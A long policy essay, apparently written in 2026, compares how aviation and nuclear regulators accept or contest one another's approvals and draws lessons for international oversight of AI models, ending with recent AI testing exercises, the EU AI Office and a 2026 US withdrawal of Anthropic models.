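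In September GE Aerospace's finance chief was confident that a durability problem with an engine seal would not delay the 777X's entry into service, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. On October 27, Boeing's chief executive said that the FAA had still not authorised the company to complete the certification flight tests, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026). Boeing also said the aircraft would be delayed further because its engines were still awaiting approval, airliners.de reported in *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. Aviation Week's podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also described certification as heading for another delay.

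Stricter validation does not explain all seven years. Test aircraft had to stop flying several times while Boeing fixed defects, including some in parts that hold the engines. A long examination is also not necessarily thorough.

However, late changes are expensive. Boeing must modify about 30 finished 777-9s before delivery and expects the work to take several years. A frontier AI developer could update copies of its software far more cheaply, but might have to repeat long safety tests after changing the model. It would therefore have good reason to ask foreign regulators for their requirements before training ended.

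### Withdrawing approvals from Russia

In March 2022 EASA suspended its approvals of several Russian designs, including the Sukhoi Superjet and a version of the Tupolev Tu-204, because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. It also stopped work on pending Russian applications. EASA had not announced a newly discovered defect in the aircraft, whereas the MAX dispute was about the aircraft itself.

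The decision still had a safety reason. An approval depends on continuing contact between the authorities and the manufacturer, which must report failures and send out corrections. Sanctions prevented much of that contact, so EASA could no longer properly oversee the designs, even if the aircraft had not changed.

Few European airlines flew Russian airliners, so the suspension caused little disruption in the EU. The larger problem was in Russia, where airlines leased hundreds of Western aircraft, many registered in Bermuda. Bermuda suspended these aircraft's airworthiness certificates because it could no longer ensure proper oversight. Russia responded with a law that let airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register, often without the owners' consent. ICAO then raised a significant safety concern, and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating to Category 2.

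Many of the aircraft kept flying inside Russia without normal access to parts and technical support. Their owners and foreign regulators could keep them out of other countries but couldn't make Russia ground them. A country that held an AI model's weights could likewise keep running the model after every foreign authority had withdrawn approval. It would mainly lose access to the developer's updates and warnings, and that loss might make the model more dangerous to use.

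### The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft

In January 2026, the United States moved closer to using certification openly for political ends. Canada had not yet approved four American business jets, the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800. On January 29, President Trump announced on social media that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

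The announcement alarmed airlines because they use many Canadian-built regional jets. The data company Cirium counted about 150 Global Express jets on the American register. A White House official then indicated that the threat did not apply to aircraft already in operation. The FAA does not appear to have withdrawn any Canadian design approval as a result.

The dispute may have reflected a real technical disagreement. The FAA had reportedly given Gulfstream extra time to show that the newer jets met rules on ice in the fuel system, and Canada did not have to accept that arrangement. EASA had already approved all four aircraft, but this doesn't prove that Canada was being unreasonable, because two competent authorities can disagree about whether an aircraft should enter service before the manufacturer has finished all the tests.

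The threat would also have been legally difficult to carry out. American law lets the FAA suspend or revoke a certificate when safety and the public interest require it, and the holder can appeal. A delay in processing an American company's application is not evidence that a Canadian aircraft is unsafe.

The DC-10 ruling would have been another obstacle. If a Canadian airline flew a Canadian-registered aircraft to New York, the FAA could reject its airworthiness certificate only by alleging that Canada had not observed ICAO's minimum standards. The argument that the judges left open in 1981 would have been little help to the FAA, because Canada had issued the original type certificates for these designs. The ruling gives much less protection to an American airline flying the same model under American registration, because Article 33 concerns other countries' certificates.

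Threats of this kind can damage a system of reliance even if nobody carries them out. If a government wins an approval by threatening its partner's exports, other countries have less reason to treat that approval as evidence that the product is safe. They may also suspect political motives the next time either authority raises a genuine objection. If the United States and China relied on each other's examinations of AI models, both would need some way to keep trade disputes out of those examinations, such as a requirement to publish the technical reasons for refusing or withdrawing approval.

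### How Chernobyl led to a treaty

An importing country's aviation authority can put pressure on a foreign manufacturer that wants to sell aircraft there. In nuclear power, the strongest doubts may come from neighbours who lack this leverage because they are not buying anything.

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union did not promptly warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactive material two days later, before the Soviet government announced the accident. By September, governments had adopted the two conventions on early notification and assistance. These dealt with the most obvious failure, the lack of prompt warning, but didn't require countries to make their reactors safer.

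The Convention on Nuclear Safety took much longer. After communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, Western countries became more worried about the Soviet-designed reactors there. An IAEA conference in September 1991 supported work on a convention, and governments adopted the text in June 1994. Some governments had wanted more detailed obligations, but the negotiators settled on general principles and peer review, which countries with very different reactors and regulators could accept.

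Chernobyl therefore made a treaty possible, but states kept control over licensing. The convention came eight years after the accident, too late to be an emergency response.

The EU doubted foreign licences for eight Soviet-designed reactors, and it used the prospect of membership to get them closed. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had licensed the reactors under their own laws, and the nuclear convention gave outsiders no right to close them. But the three countries wanted to join the EU, so before they were admitted they committed to closing all eight, including two in Lithuania of the same general type as Chernobyl's. The EU helped pay for dismantling the reactors, and the last one closed at the end of 2009.

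### Why the Swiss amendment became a declaration

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 again raised the question of what to require of older plants. Many countries reviewed whether their reactors could withstand earthquakes, flooding and loss of power, but each decided for itself which improvements to require. In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the design article of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants to identify and make improvements.

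The difficult part of the proposal was its extension to existing plants. A designer can add protection to a new reactor fairly cheaply, but rebuilding an old one may cost so much that the owner would rather close it. The proposal had strong support in Europe, but the United States and Russia opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would take years and could leave countries with different obligations. Cost was probably also a consideration, because the United States had a large fleet of older reactors.

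In 2014 more than two-thirds of the parties at a review meeting voted to send the amendment to a diplomatic conference. Without consensus, adopting it there would have required the support of two-thirds of all the convention's parties. It would have entered into force only after three-quarters had ratified it, and only for those parties. Supporters could therefore have spent years on an amendment that still did not bind the countries they most wanted to influence.

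At the conference in Vienna on February 9, 2015, the parties concluded that they couldn't reach consensus on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It keeps a similar objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It also asks countries to take the IAEA's safety standards into account in their national rules.

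The wording on existing plants lets a government decide that an upgrade is too expensive. The parties agreed to report on these principles at their review meetings, but the declaration gave them no new power to make a country improve a plant.

Supporters of the declaration could fairly say that it applied at once to every party, including the United States and Russia. An amendment might have strengthened obligations only for countries that were already planning improvements. Even so, a major accident in a rich country with a long-established nuclear industry was not enough to produce a binding worldwide duty to upgrade old reactors.

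EASA could obtain changes from Boeing much more easily because it could keep the MAX out of European service until it was satisfied. It didn't need a treaty amendment or the agreement of two-thirds of the world's regulators. Countries worried about a foreign AI model would be in a similar position if the developer needed their customers. If the main danger came from the model's use elsewhere, they would be more like countries near a foreign reactor.

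### What case reports can prove

A good accident investigation can show how an approval went wrong. The MAX reviewers traced how the FAA lost track of a changing software function, and their findings show that limited validation can't be relied on to catch the first examiner's mistakes. But one case can't show how often such mistakes happen. The review's chair put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so nearly all approvals that one country accepts from another appear to work. Some of those designs may contain errors that no flight has yet exposed. Validators may also have caught dangerous errors in other designs before delivery, which would rarely lead to a public report.

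The Joint Authorities Technical Review had limits too. It met in person for four weeks in total, and its recommendations came from individual members rather than a consensus. It had no maintenance experts, so it could not judge whether maintenance training was adequate. Because its job was to examine the FAA's certification of the flight controls, its findings are stronger evidence about the FAA than about the foreign authorities that relied on the FAA. Nobody can test whether a fuller European examination during the 2017 validation would have caught the problem with MCAS.

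Hindsight also affects how people judge a ban. China's decision to ground the MAX looks wise because the aircraft had a dangerous flaw. The American ban on European DC-10s looks excessive partly because better inspection and maintenance were enough to return the aircraft to service. In both cases, officials had to act before they knew the full cause. Judging these decisions fairly means considering the evidence officials had at the time and the likely consequences of waiting, but public records often leave out much of both.

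Political cases are even harder to interpret, because governments have reasons to present a trade or foreign-policy decision as a safety decision. The Russian and Canadian disputes show that governments will use approvals, or threaten to, for purposes other than judging a design. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the frequency could be quite different for AI models, which matter more to military and economic competition than business jets do.

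## One design before several regulators: Concorde, CFM engines, ITER and power reactors

The disputes over the 737 MAX and the Canadian jets involved aircraft with one home country, so it was clear which authority should have examined them first. An AI model built by several states might have no single home country. Britain and France had this problem with Concorde, and the United States and France have it with CFM jet engines. The seven members of the ITER fusion project avoided it by accepting the host country's regulator. Power reactors are a different case, because several national regulators have examined almost the same design and asked for different changes.

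### Concorde's two home authorities

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed by treaty to develop a supersonic airliner and share the costs equally. A British and a French manufacturer built the airframe together, and another pair built the engines, with no joint company. Authorities in both countries, which were paying for the aircraft, then had to decide whether it was safe.

Existing airworthiness rules were written for airliners that flew slower than sound. The British and French authorities therefore wrote a common set of standards for supersonic transports while the manufacturers were still developing Concorde. Test flights totalled more than 5,000 hours. Each country still issued its own certificate, France in October 1975 and Britain in December.

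The two authorities had worked together for decades before their most serious disagreement. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, France immediately grounded the airline's remaining Concordes, but British Airways kept flying its own for about three weeks. The two countries agreed once investigators concluded in mid-August that a burst tyre could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and both suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. They restored the certificates in September 2001, after the manufacturers had lined the fuel tanks and the airlines had adopted stronger tyres.

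The United States allowed Concorde flights long before the FAA certified the aircraft's design. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, British and French airworthiness certificates were enough for British and French aircraft to fly there. The main American objection was noise. In February 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed a 16-month trial of up to two flights a day to Washington and four to New York, and the Washington service began that May.

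The FAA issued Concorde a type certificate only in January 1979, when the American airline Braniff wanted to fly the aircraft between Washington and Dallas. The aircraft switched to American registration for that leg, so foreign certificates were no longer enough. The FAA could have checked the design independently, since the US government hadn't paid for the aircraft, but by then Concorde had been carrying passengers for three years.

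### How New York kept Concorde out

Despite Coleman's permission, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs Kennedy airport, barred Concorde in March 1976 while it studied the aircraft's noise at other airports. It then kept extending the ban, and the two airlines sued.

In May 1977 a federal judge ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the ban. An appeals court disagreed in June, holding that an airport's owner may set its own noise rules if they are reasonable and don't discriminate. It sent the case back to the judge, who ruled in August that the ban was unreasonable. The appeals court upheld that decision in September because the Port Authority had gone so long without settling on a noise standard for Concorde. On October 17 the Supreme Court refused to keep the ban in place. A Concorde landed two days later, and scheduled flights began in November.

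The courts objected to an indefinite delay, without deciding that Concorde was quiet or that national approval left local bodies without a say. A treaty on AI models could likewise prevent indefinite delay by letting a country refuse a jointly examined model only if the country published a standard that the developer could try to meet, and decided by a fixed date. Countries could still raise real local objections, but would find it harder to block a foreign model by never finishing the review.

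### How two authorities divide the work on a CFM engine

CFM International makes engines for many Boeing and Airbus airliners. General Electric and the French company Snecma, now part of Safran, agreed to create it in 1974. It has legal entities in the United States and France but uses its parents' staff and factories. Each parent designs and makes its own sections of the engine.

CFM's French entity applies for and holds the type certificates, so under the usual rule EASA would examine a new engine first and the FAA would validate it. Instead, the FAA and EASA's *Working Arrangement for CFM International SA* (2015) makes the United States and France joint States of Design, with the FAA acting for the United States and EASA for France. EASA's 2015 edition of the wider procedures includes the arrangement as an annex, and the two agencies signed it again without changes in 2018.

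The two authorities try to meet CFM well before it applies, to agree on how to handle any new technology. Each then consults the other about special conditions and sets its own certification basis. CFM draws up one checklist covering both sets of rules, and the authorities divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Most items on the checklist | One authority, whose findings the other accepts without further review |
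| Items that need both, such as some new technology | Both, using a single document to record how they settled the issue |
| Type certificate | Each authority issues its own |
| Changes that affect the engine's limits, the life of its parts or how it fits the aircraft | Both approve |
| Other design changes | The authority where the change originated, or the company under delegated powers, on behalf of both |
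| Factory oversight | The FAA at General Electric, the French authority at Snecma |
| Unsafe conditions in service | Each authority can issue its own order, or both can agree to delegate the work to one |

The two certificates cover identical engines, so either company's factory can produce engines for both markets. The authorities can share work even when their rules differ. If the FAA has a requirement that EASA lacks, and Snecma is doing the relevant test, the two authorities should make every effort to let EASA oversee the test. The FAA and EASA expect fewer items to need both authorities than in a comparable validation.

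Each authority remains completely responsible for its own certificate. An authority must tell its partner before revoking its own certificate, but it doesn't need the partner's consent.

Joint responsibility for the engines has not always led to joint action. A fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines flight in August 2016. The FAA proposed inspections a year later, but had not made them compulsory when another blade broke in April 2018, leading to a passenger's death. EASA had ordered inspections a few weeks before the second accident, but gave airlines nine months to complete them, so they might not have caught the blade in time. Both authorities issued emergency orders three days after the accident.

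Another weakness is delegation to industry, which the FAA supervised poorly on the 737 MAX. The FAA can let General Electric's authorised staff manage a CFM project, and EASA gives CFM some powers to approve its own work. An authority that accepts its partner's finding may therefore be relying on a company employee's judgement.

This is the clearest model for an AI developer owned by two countries. For example, one regulator could test whether the developer's AI model helps people make biological weapons while the other tested its hacking abilities, and each could then issue its own deployment authorisation. But the FAA and its European partners had decades of experience with CFM engines and with each other's rules. The FAA and EASA say that history is why they trust each other enough to skip most duplicate reviews. Two AI regulators would have to duplicate much more of the work at first.

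### ITER under French law

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed its founding agreement in November 2006 and created an international organisation to build and run the plant.

ITER's legal immunities as an international organisation could keep national inspectors out, so Article 14 of the ITER agreement requires it to observe the host country's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and environmental protection. ITER therefore needs French permission, like any other nuclear operator in France. France authorised construction of the plant in November 2012, and the other members do not license it separately.

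The French nuclear regulator, ASN, also set a hold point before ITER could start joining the large steel sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. In January 2022 ASN declined to release it. The regulator had three main concerns:

- ITER had not shown that the planned shielding would protect workers well enough from radiation.
- Extra shielding would add weight, and ITER had to show that the building's foundations could carry it.
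- Some vessel sections did not match their planned dimensions, so ITER had to show that it could weld them together properly.

The first two problems were linked, because fixing the shielding could overload the foundations. Both were also much easier to deal with before assembly.

ITER lowered the first section into the assembly pit in May 2022 but took it out again in July 2023 for repairs. By then it had also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. ITER had planned to produce its first plasma in 2025 and start using its full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2035. In 2024 it published a new schedule, which set the start of research for 2034 and the use of deuterium and tritium for 2039. It estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion. The 2034 machine will be more complete than the one planned for 2025, so the gap between those two dates overstates the delay.

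The hold point accounts for only part of ITER's delay. The pandemic, late components and the manufacturing defects would have delayed the project anyway. The refusal may even have saved time if it stopped ITER from welding faulty sections together.

ITER has since resumed assembly. It lowered a repaired section into the pit in April 2025 and hired Westinghouse that June to weld all nine sections together. It also planned to build up its safety case in steps, using results from early operation before introducing tritium. ASN merged with its technical support institute in January 2025 to form ASNR, which must authorise the plant before it uses tritium.

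A national regulator can therefore stop a project that seven members, including several of the world's most powerful states, are paying for. But the members had good reason to accept French control, because an accident at ITER would mainly endanger people in France and no other country has to decide whether to admit the reactor. The members of an international AI developer would face risks at home from a model built abroad, so they'd have more reason to demand a say in the host regulator's decision. ITER is a useful precedent for supervising the developer's site and training runs, but much less useful for deciding whether other countries should accept the finished model.

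### One objection to the EPR, and different remedies

The EPR is a large French reactor design. By 2009 Finland and France were each building one, and British regulators were reviewing the design. On November 2 that year, the three countries' regulators issued a joint statement about its control systems.

A reactor has systems that run it in normal conditions and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. The two should be independent, so that one fault can't disable both. The regulators said the EPR's original design had too many complex connections between the two kinds of system. They told the manufacturer, Areva, and the plants' operators to improve it, and the companies agreed. The regulators expected the solutions in each country to be similar but not necessarily identical.

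The three regulators did reach different solutions. *Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements* (Carson, 2021), a report for the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, compares how they dealt with a fairly common disturbance in which the main protection system also fails. France allowed the plant to rely on another automatic safety system that ran on the same computer platform as the normal controls. Finland and Britain instead required a backup that didn't use computers.

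The three regulators agreed on the principle and agreed that the original design violated it, but they disagreed about how much independence was enough. The written rules may not reveal such differences. Carson found that acceptance criteria can depend on discussions within a regulator or on the views of particular assessors. Two AI regulators could both require a model's safeguards to be "robust" and still disagree about whether the same test results meet that requirement.

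The joint statement also came late. Construction had begun in Finland in 2005 and in France in 2007, so the designers had to rework the control systems during construction. The Finnish regulator did not approve the overall design of the control systems until 2014. Joint work would probably have saved more if it had begun before construction.

### Two countries review the AP1000

Westinghouse's AP1000 is an American reactor design whose safety systems rely largely on gravity and natural circulation. American and British regulators reviewed it separately, and their reviews overlapped for several years.

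| Review | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design certification | March 2002 | January 2006 | 3 years 10 months |
| US amended design | May 2007 | December 2011 | 4 years 7 months |
| UK review to interim approval | August 2007 | December 2011 | 4 years 4 months |
| UK review of the remaining issues | 2014 | March 2017 | About 2½ years |

The British process took more than nine and a half years, including over two years when Westinghouse paused it because it had no British customer ready to build. The interim approval in 2011 left 51 issues open. The UK accepted the design once Westinghouse had resolved them, but the company planning to build it closed after its owner withdrew in 2018, and no AP1000 has been built in Britain.

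Some of the extra work concerned how to classify equipment. Westinghouse had used American standards that divided control equipment into two classes, safety-related and not safety-related, but the British regulator preferred an international system with four classes. The standby diesel generators and the pumps that supply water during start-up were in a low class in the United States but a higher one in Britain. A higher class can mean stricter quality requirements and different suppliers.

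Carson argues that changes like these turn a proven design back into a new one, with no clear benefit to overall safety. But in one of the report's own examples, Hitachi-GE took its ABWR reactor to Britain and added another cooling circuit for the spent fuel pool to meet the regulator's expectations. Carson acknowledges that this made the cooling system better able to survive a single failure and spared operators a complicated task.

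Foreign requirements can also spread to the designer's home country. Regulators in Finland and Hungary required extra protection systems of a different type on Russian-designed reactors. Since 2016, new designs in Russia have included such systems too, although some differences remain. The report's examples show that some of the duplicated work was useful, but they can't show how often a second review finds a real weakness, because they come from four reactor companies describing their own difficulties.

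### What the nuclear industry wanted to copy from aviation

In 2007 the World Nuclear Association set up a group called CORDEL to promote standard reactor designs that companies could sell in many countries with few changes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the group published a three-step plan in 2010. Regulators would first share their assessments, then validate one another's design approvals through a simplified procedure. Finally, a team of national regulators or an international organisation would certify designs for all participating countries, leaving each national regulator to assess the site and supervise construction and operation.

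CORDEL then compared nuclear licensing with aircraft certification in the World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management*. Its lessons included the value of a UN-backed political agreement on basic safety requirements and of agreements between countries to accept one another's design approvals. National regulators would keep their responsibilities within that framework.

The group was equally interested in what happens after approval. An aircraft's manufacturer remains involved whenever a safety problem appears, whereas each nuclear operator may modify its own plant, so reactors of the same model gradually diverge. CORDEL's example was the emergency venting system on reactors like those at Fukushima, which operators had upgraded as they preferred. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach* (2013) reports that CORDEL recommended giving the designer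 at least an advisory role, so that important improvements reach every reactor of the same design.

This part of the comparison probably suits AI better than it suits reactors. A developer can usually correct every copy of a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot control copies whose weights other people have downloaded.

Aviation is a little less orderly than the comparison suggests. The country where an aircraft is registered makes the final decision on an airworthiness directive, although the World Nuclear Association describes a directive from the State of Design as requiring other authorities to act. According to Nuclear Engineering International, some aviation practices are also hard to transfer because there are far more aircraft than reactors, reactor operators have more time to react in a severe accident, and the two industries have very different liability rules.

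CORDEL has since become less ambitious. In *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment*, Carson, Nichols and Mirmiran (2023) noted that even aviation has no international design certificate after decades of cooperation, and called one for reactors unrealistic, at least in the short term. They now want each regulator to be able to use all or part of another's review in its own process.

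They estimate that a design review in each country costs about $60 million in regulator's fees, plus $180 million to $240 million that the reactor company spends itself. Reviews in four countries could cost more than $1 billion. The figure for the company's spending is a rough estimate, set at three to four times the fees, and it comes from an industry that would benefit from fewer reviews.

### Why regulators declined full mutual recognition

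In the 2000s, nuclear regulators considered a Multinational Design Approval Programme, in which one regulator could use another's certification instead of carrying out a complete review. According to Carson and colleagues, the participants decided that they could not achieve this given its scope and their resources. They renamed it the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme and used it to compare their separate reviews. American, British and Chinese regulators, for example, shared what they learned about the AP1000 reactor, but each made its own decision.

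Law was a large part of the reason. National law makes each regulator answerable for the reactors it licenses, and the programme's members insisted on keeping sovereign authority over their decisions. After an accident, a regulator that had relied on a foreign review would still have to defend the licence in its country's courts and parliament. Carson and colleagues want governments to give regulators an explicit mandate to use foreign reviews, so that nobody accuses the regulators of skipping their own reviews.

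Regulators also faced practical obstacles. Reviewers often need designers' trade secrets, which export controls or security rules may prevent one regulator from sending to another. Countries demonstrate safety in different ways, so a foreign finding may not cover what the local regulator has to decide. Cooperation also takes staff time, and the same few specialists have ended up working on many of the joint projects.

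Mutual recognition is still possible in nuclear safety. Countries already validate one another's approvals of packages for transporting radioactive material. *Harmonization of Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing* (Lee, 2020) describes a package for uranium hexafluoride that France approved in December 2018. The Netherlands and Sweden each validated the French certificate within six weeks, mainly by checking paperwork. Packages are much simpler than reactors, and the IAEA's transport rules set specific tests for them.

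Even this cooperation depends on regular meetings. In 2006 Britain and France agreed to accept each other's package approvals as evidence that a design met the IAEA's rules, and to hold regular technical meetings. Lee reports that they rescinded the agreement when they failed to hold enough of them. AI regulators that relied on one another would have to keep funding such meetings after public attention faded, and would probably need them more often because the tests would change faster.

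### Joint reviews of small reactors

Since 2019, regulators have focused on joint reviews of specific designs, mostly small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories and sell in large numbers. The most advanced example is the BWRX-300, designed by GE Hitachi (now GE Vernova Hitachi). American and Canadian regulators signed a general cooperation agreement in August 2019 and a charter for work on this reactor in September 2022. They drew up joint plans on the overall safety case, the fuel, and a steel-and-concrete construction method.

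Carson and colleagues observed in 2023 that the Canadian and US regulators had published joint reports on several reactors but done little joint assessment. In April 2025, Canada licensed construction of the first BWRX-300 reactor, at Darlington in Ontario. In July, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted for review the Tennessee Valley Authority's application to build one at Clinch River, aiming to finish by December 2026.

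That target gives the NRC about 17 months, which is quick for a new reactor. Cooperation with Canada may have helped, but the American government had also ordered the NRC to speed up its licensing, so we can't tell from the timetable alone how much time the joint work saved. The two countries still issue separate permits for the same design.

European regulators tried a joint review at an earlier stage. In June 2022 the French, Finnish and Czech regulators began examining the main safety features of Nuward, a small reactor planned by the French company EDF. The Netherlands, Poland and Sweden later joined, according to Wilton Park's *Ensuring the legislative and regulatory framework to facilitate expanded access* (2024). The first three regulators found that they could accept the same feature under different rules and disagree about a feature under similar ones. Regulators may therefore gain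 more from examining a real design together than from spending years making their rules identical.

In July 2024 EDF abandoned that version of Nuward for one based on more proven technology. The regulators had learned about one another's methods, but many of their technical findings no longer applied. An early joint review of an AI model would have the same problem if the developer kept training the model afterwards.

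Britain and the United States went further in September 2025, when they announced a plan for nuclear reactors that had passed safety checks in one country. The other country's regulator could use those findings in its own assessment. The governments aimed to complete design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. Each regulator would still make its own final decision, so the plan was closer to validation than to acceptance.

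The plan was part of a wider technology agreement that also covered AI. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended work on that agreement over trade disagreements. Regulators can keep exchanging technical findings during such a dispute, but they're more likely to do so if their cooperation has a separate legal basis. Under such a plan, the British regulator reviewing the AP1000 might have relied on American findings instead of repeating work on parts of the design where the two countries' requirements were the same. It could still have examined the disputed equipment classes.

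The IAEA has tried to spread this kind of cooperation. In June 2022 it launched the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, with one track for governments and regulators and another for industry. The regulators' track covers sharing information, reviewing designs together before licensing, and using other regulators' findings. The initiative had published no formal results by September 2023, and Carson and colleagues noted that it seemed short of resources in some areas. By the end of 2024 the regulators' track had worked out procedures for all three kinds of cooperation and was moving on to using them.

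The procedures are voluntary and don't create an international licence. Participants at the 2024 meeting described by Wilton Park suggested aviation as a model for small reactors, but warned that complete harmonisation was neither realistic nor achievable in the near future. They advised countries new to nuclear power against copying a template set of regulations, but suggested that a country with few specialists might benefit from adopting licensing requirements similar to those of the country selling it the reactor. Its regulator could then make more use of the exporting country's review.

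## How AI models have been tested, released and withdrawn across borders so far

Nuclear regulators found differences in one another's rules by examining real reactor designs together. In 2024, governments began examining AI models together in a similar way, through new testing institutes. The institutes have no power to license models, so they have mostly compared methods. Developers decided what to release and when, until the US government intervened in 2026.

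### Joint tests by government institutes

In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The companies gave access voluntarily and could have released the models whatever the institutes found.

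That November the two institutes also helped found a wider network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members began with three joint exercises.

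| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine members, with Singapore leading on data leaks and fraud and the UK on cybersecurity | AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools |

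According to the Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the first exercise was meant to explore methods, not to produce new findings about safety. One of its benchmarks was a set of school maths problems, which are among the easiest tests of an AI model to mark. Even so, small differences in procedure and in how teams optimised the model for their computers could change the results.

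Tests of dangerous abilities leave evaluators many more choices. A team testing whether an agent can break into a computer network must decide which tools to give it, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

The second exercise showed that results can also vary by language. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise's purpose as building a better shared way to test models in many languages. The teams found that safeguards were less robust in some languages than in others, and that automated graders were not equally reliable in all of them. A regulator in Kenya therefore has a reason to run some tests itself, even if it trusts the British institute completely, much as a nuclear regulator has to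 check that a standard reactor suits the local site.

In the third exercise, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams were again mainly studying how to run such tests, so the three exercises are weak evidence of how closely institutes would agree on whether a new frontier model is safe enough to release.

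The United States, where several leading developers are based, isn't on the Australian department's list of participants in the second exercise or UK AISI's list for the third. It remained a member of the network, and its government continued to test American models directly with developers.

### What the institutes agree on

In early 2026 the network published eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also choose deliberately whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. The other points cover separate reporting of each evaluation, plain summaries for policymakers, and differences between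 languages and cultures.

An authority that wanted to rely on a foreign test report would need most of the items on this list. But the list has no pass mark, so it would not settle a disagreement like the one between nuclear regulators over the EPR's control systems.

The members also left open whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm, which tests evaluators should run first when money and time are short, and how far to standardise their reports.

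Two open questions matter most for sharing approvals. The first is how much to disclose about a model's dangerous abilities, since a detailed account may help someone reproduce them. The second is how to test a whole AI system, meaning the model together with its tools, instructions and filters. If a company in another country connects an approved model to new tools, the original test results may no longer apply to the system people there are using.

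UK AISI, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to turn the discussions into more detailed guidance later in the year.

### One European office for general-purpose models

The EU has gone further than the network by giving one office legal powers over models on behalf of all its member states. Under the AI Act of 2024, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27, much as an aircraft manufacturer deals with EASA.

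Unlike EASA, the AI Office doesn't approve products before they enter the market. A developer must document its model. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

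The Act allowed the Commission to begin using these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. As of late 2026, it is too early to tell how the Commission will use the powers against a large foreign developer.

Getting access to models could be the first difficulty. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. It also reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The institutes in the network can probably get voluntary access more easily because they can't punish developers.

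### The American order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order required officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. These partners can receive a model before its public release, so the government may see it well over 30 days before the public does.

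The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The review concentrates on hacking, but a foreign authority might be at least as worried about biological weapons or losing control of a model. Even a very thorough American review would leave that authority with much of the work to do.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public three days earlier. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

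| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| June 26 | The government lets a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

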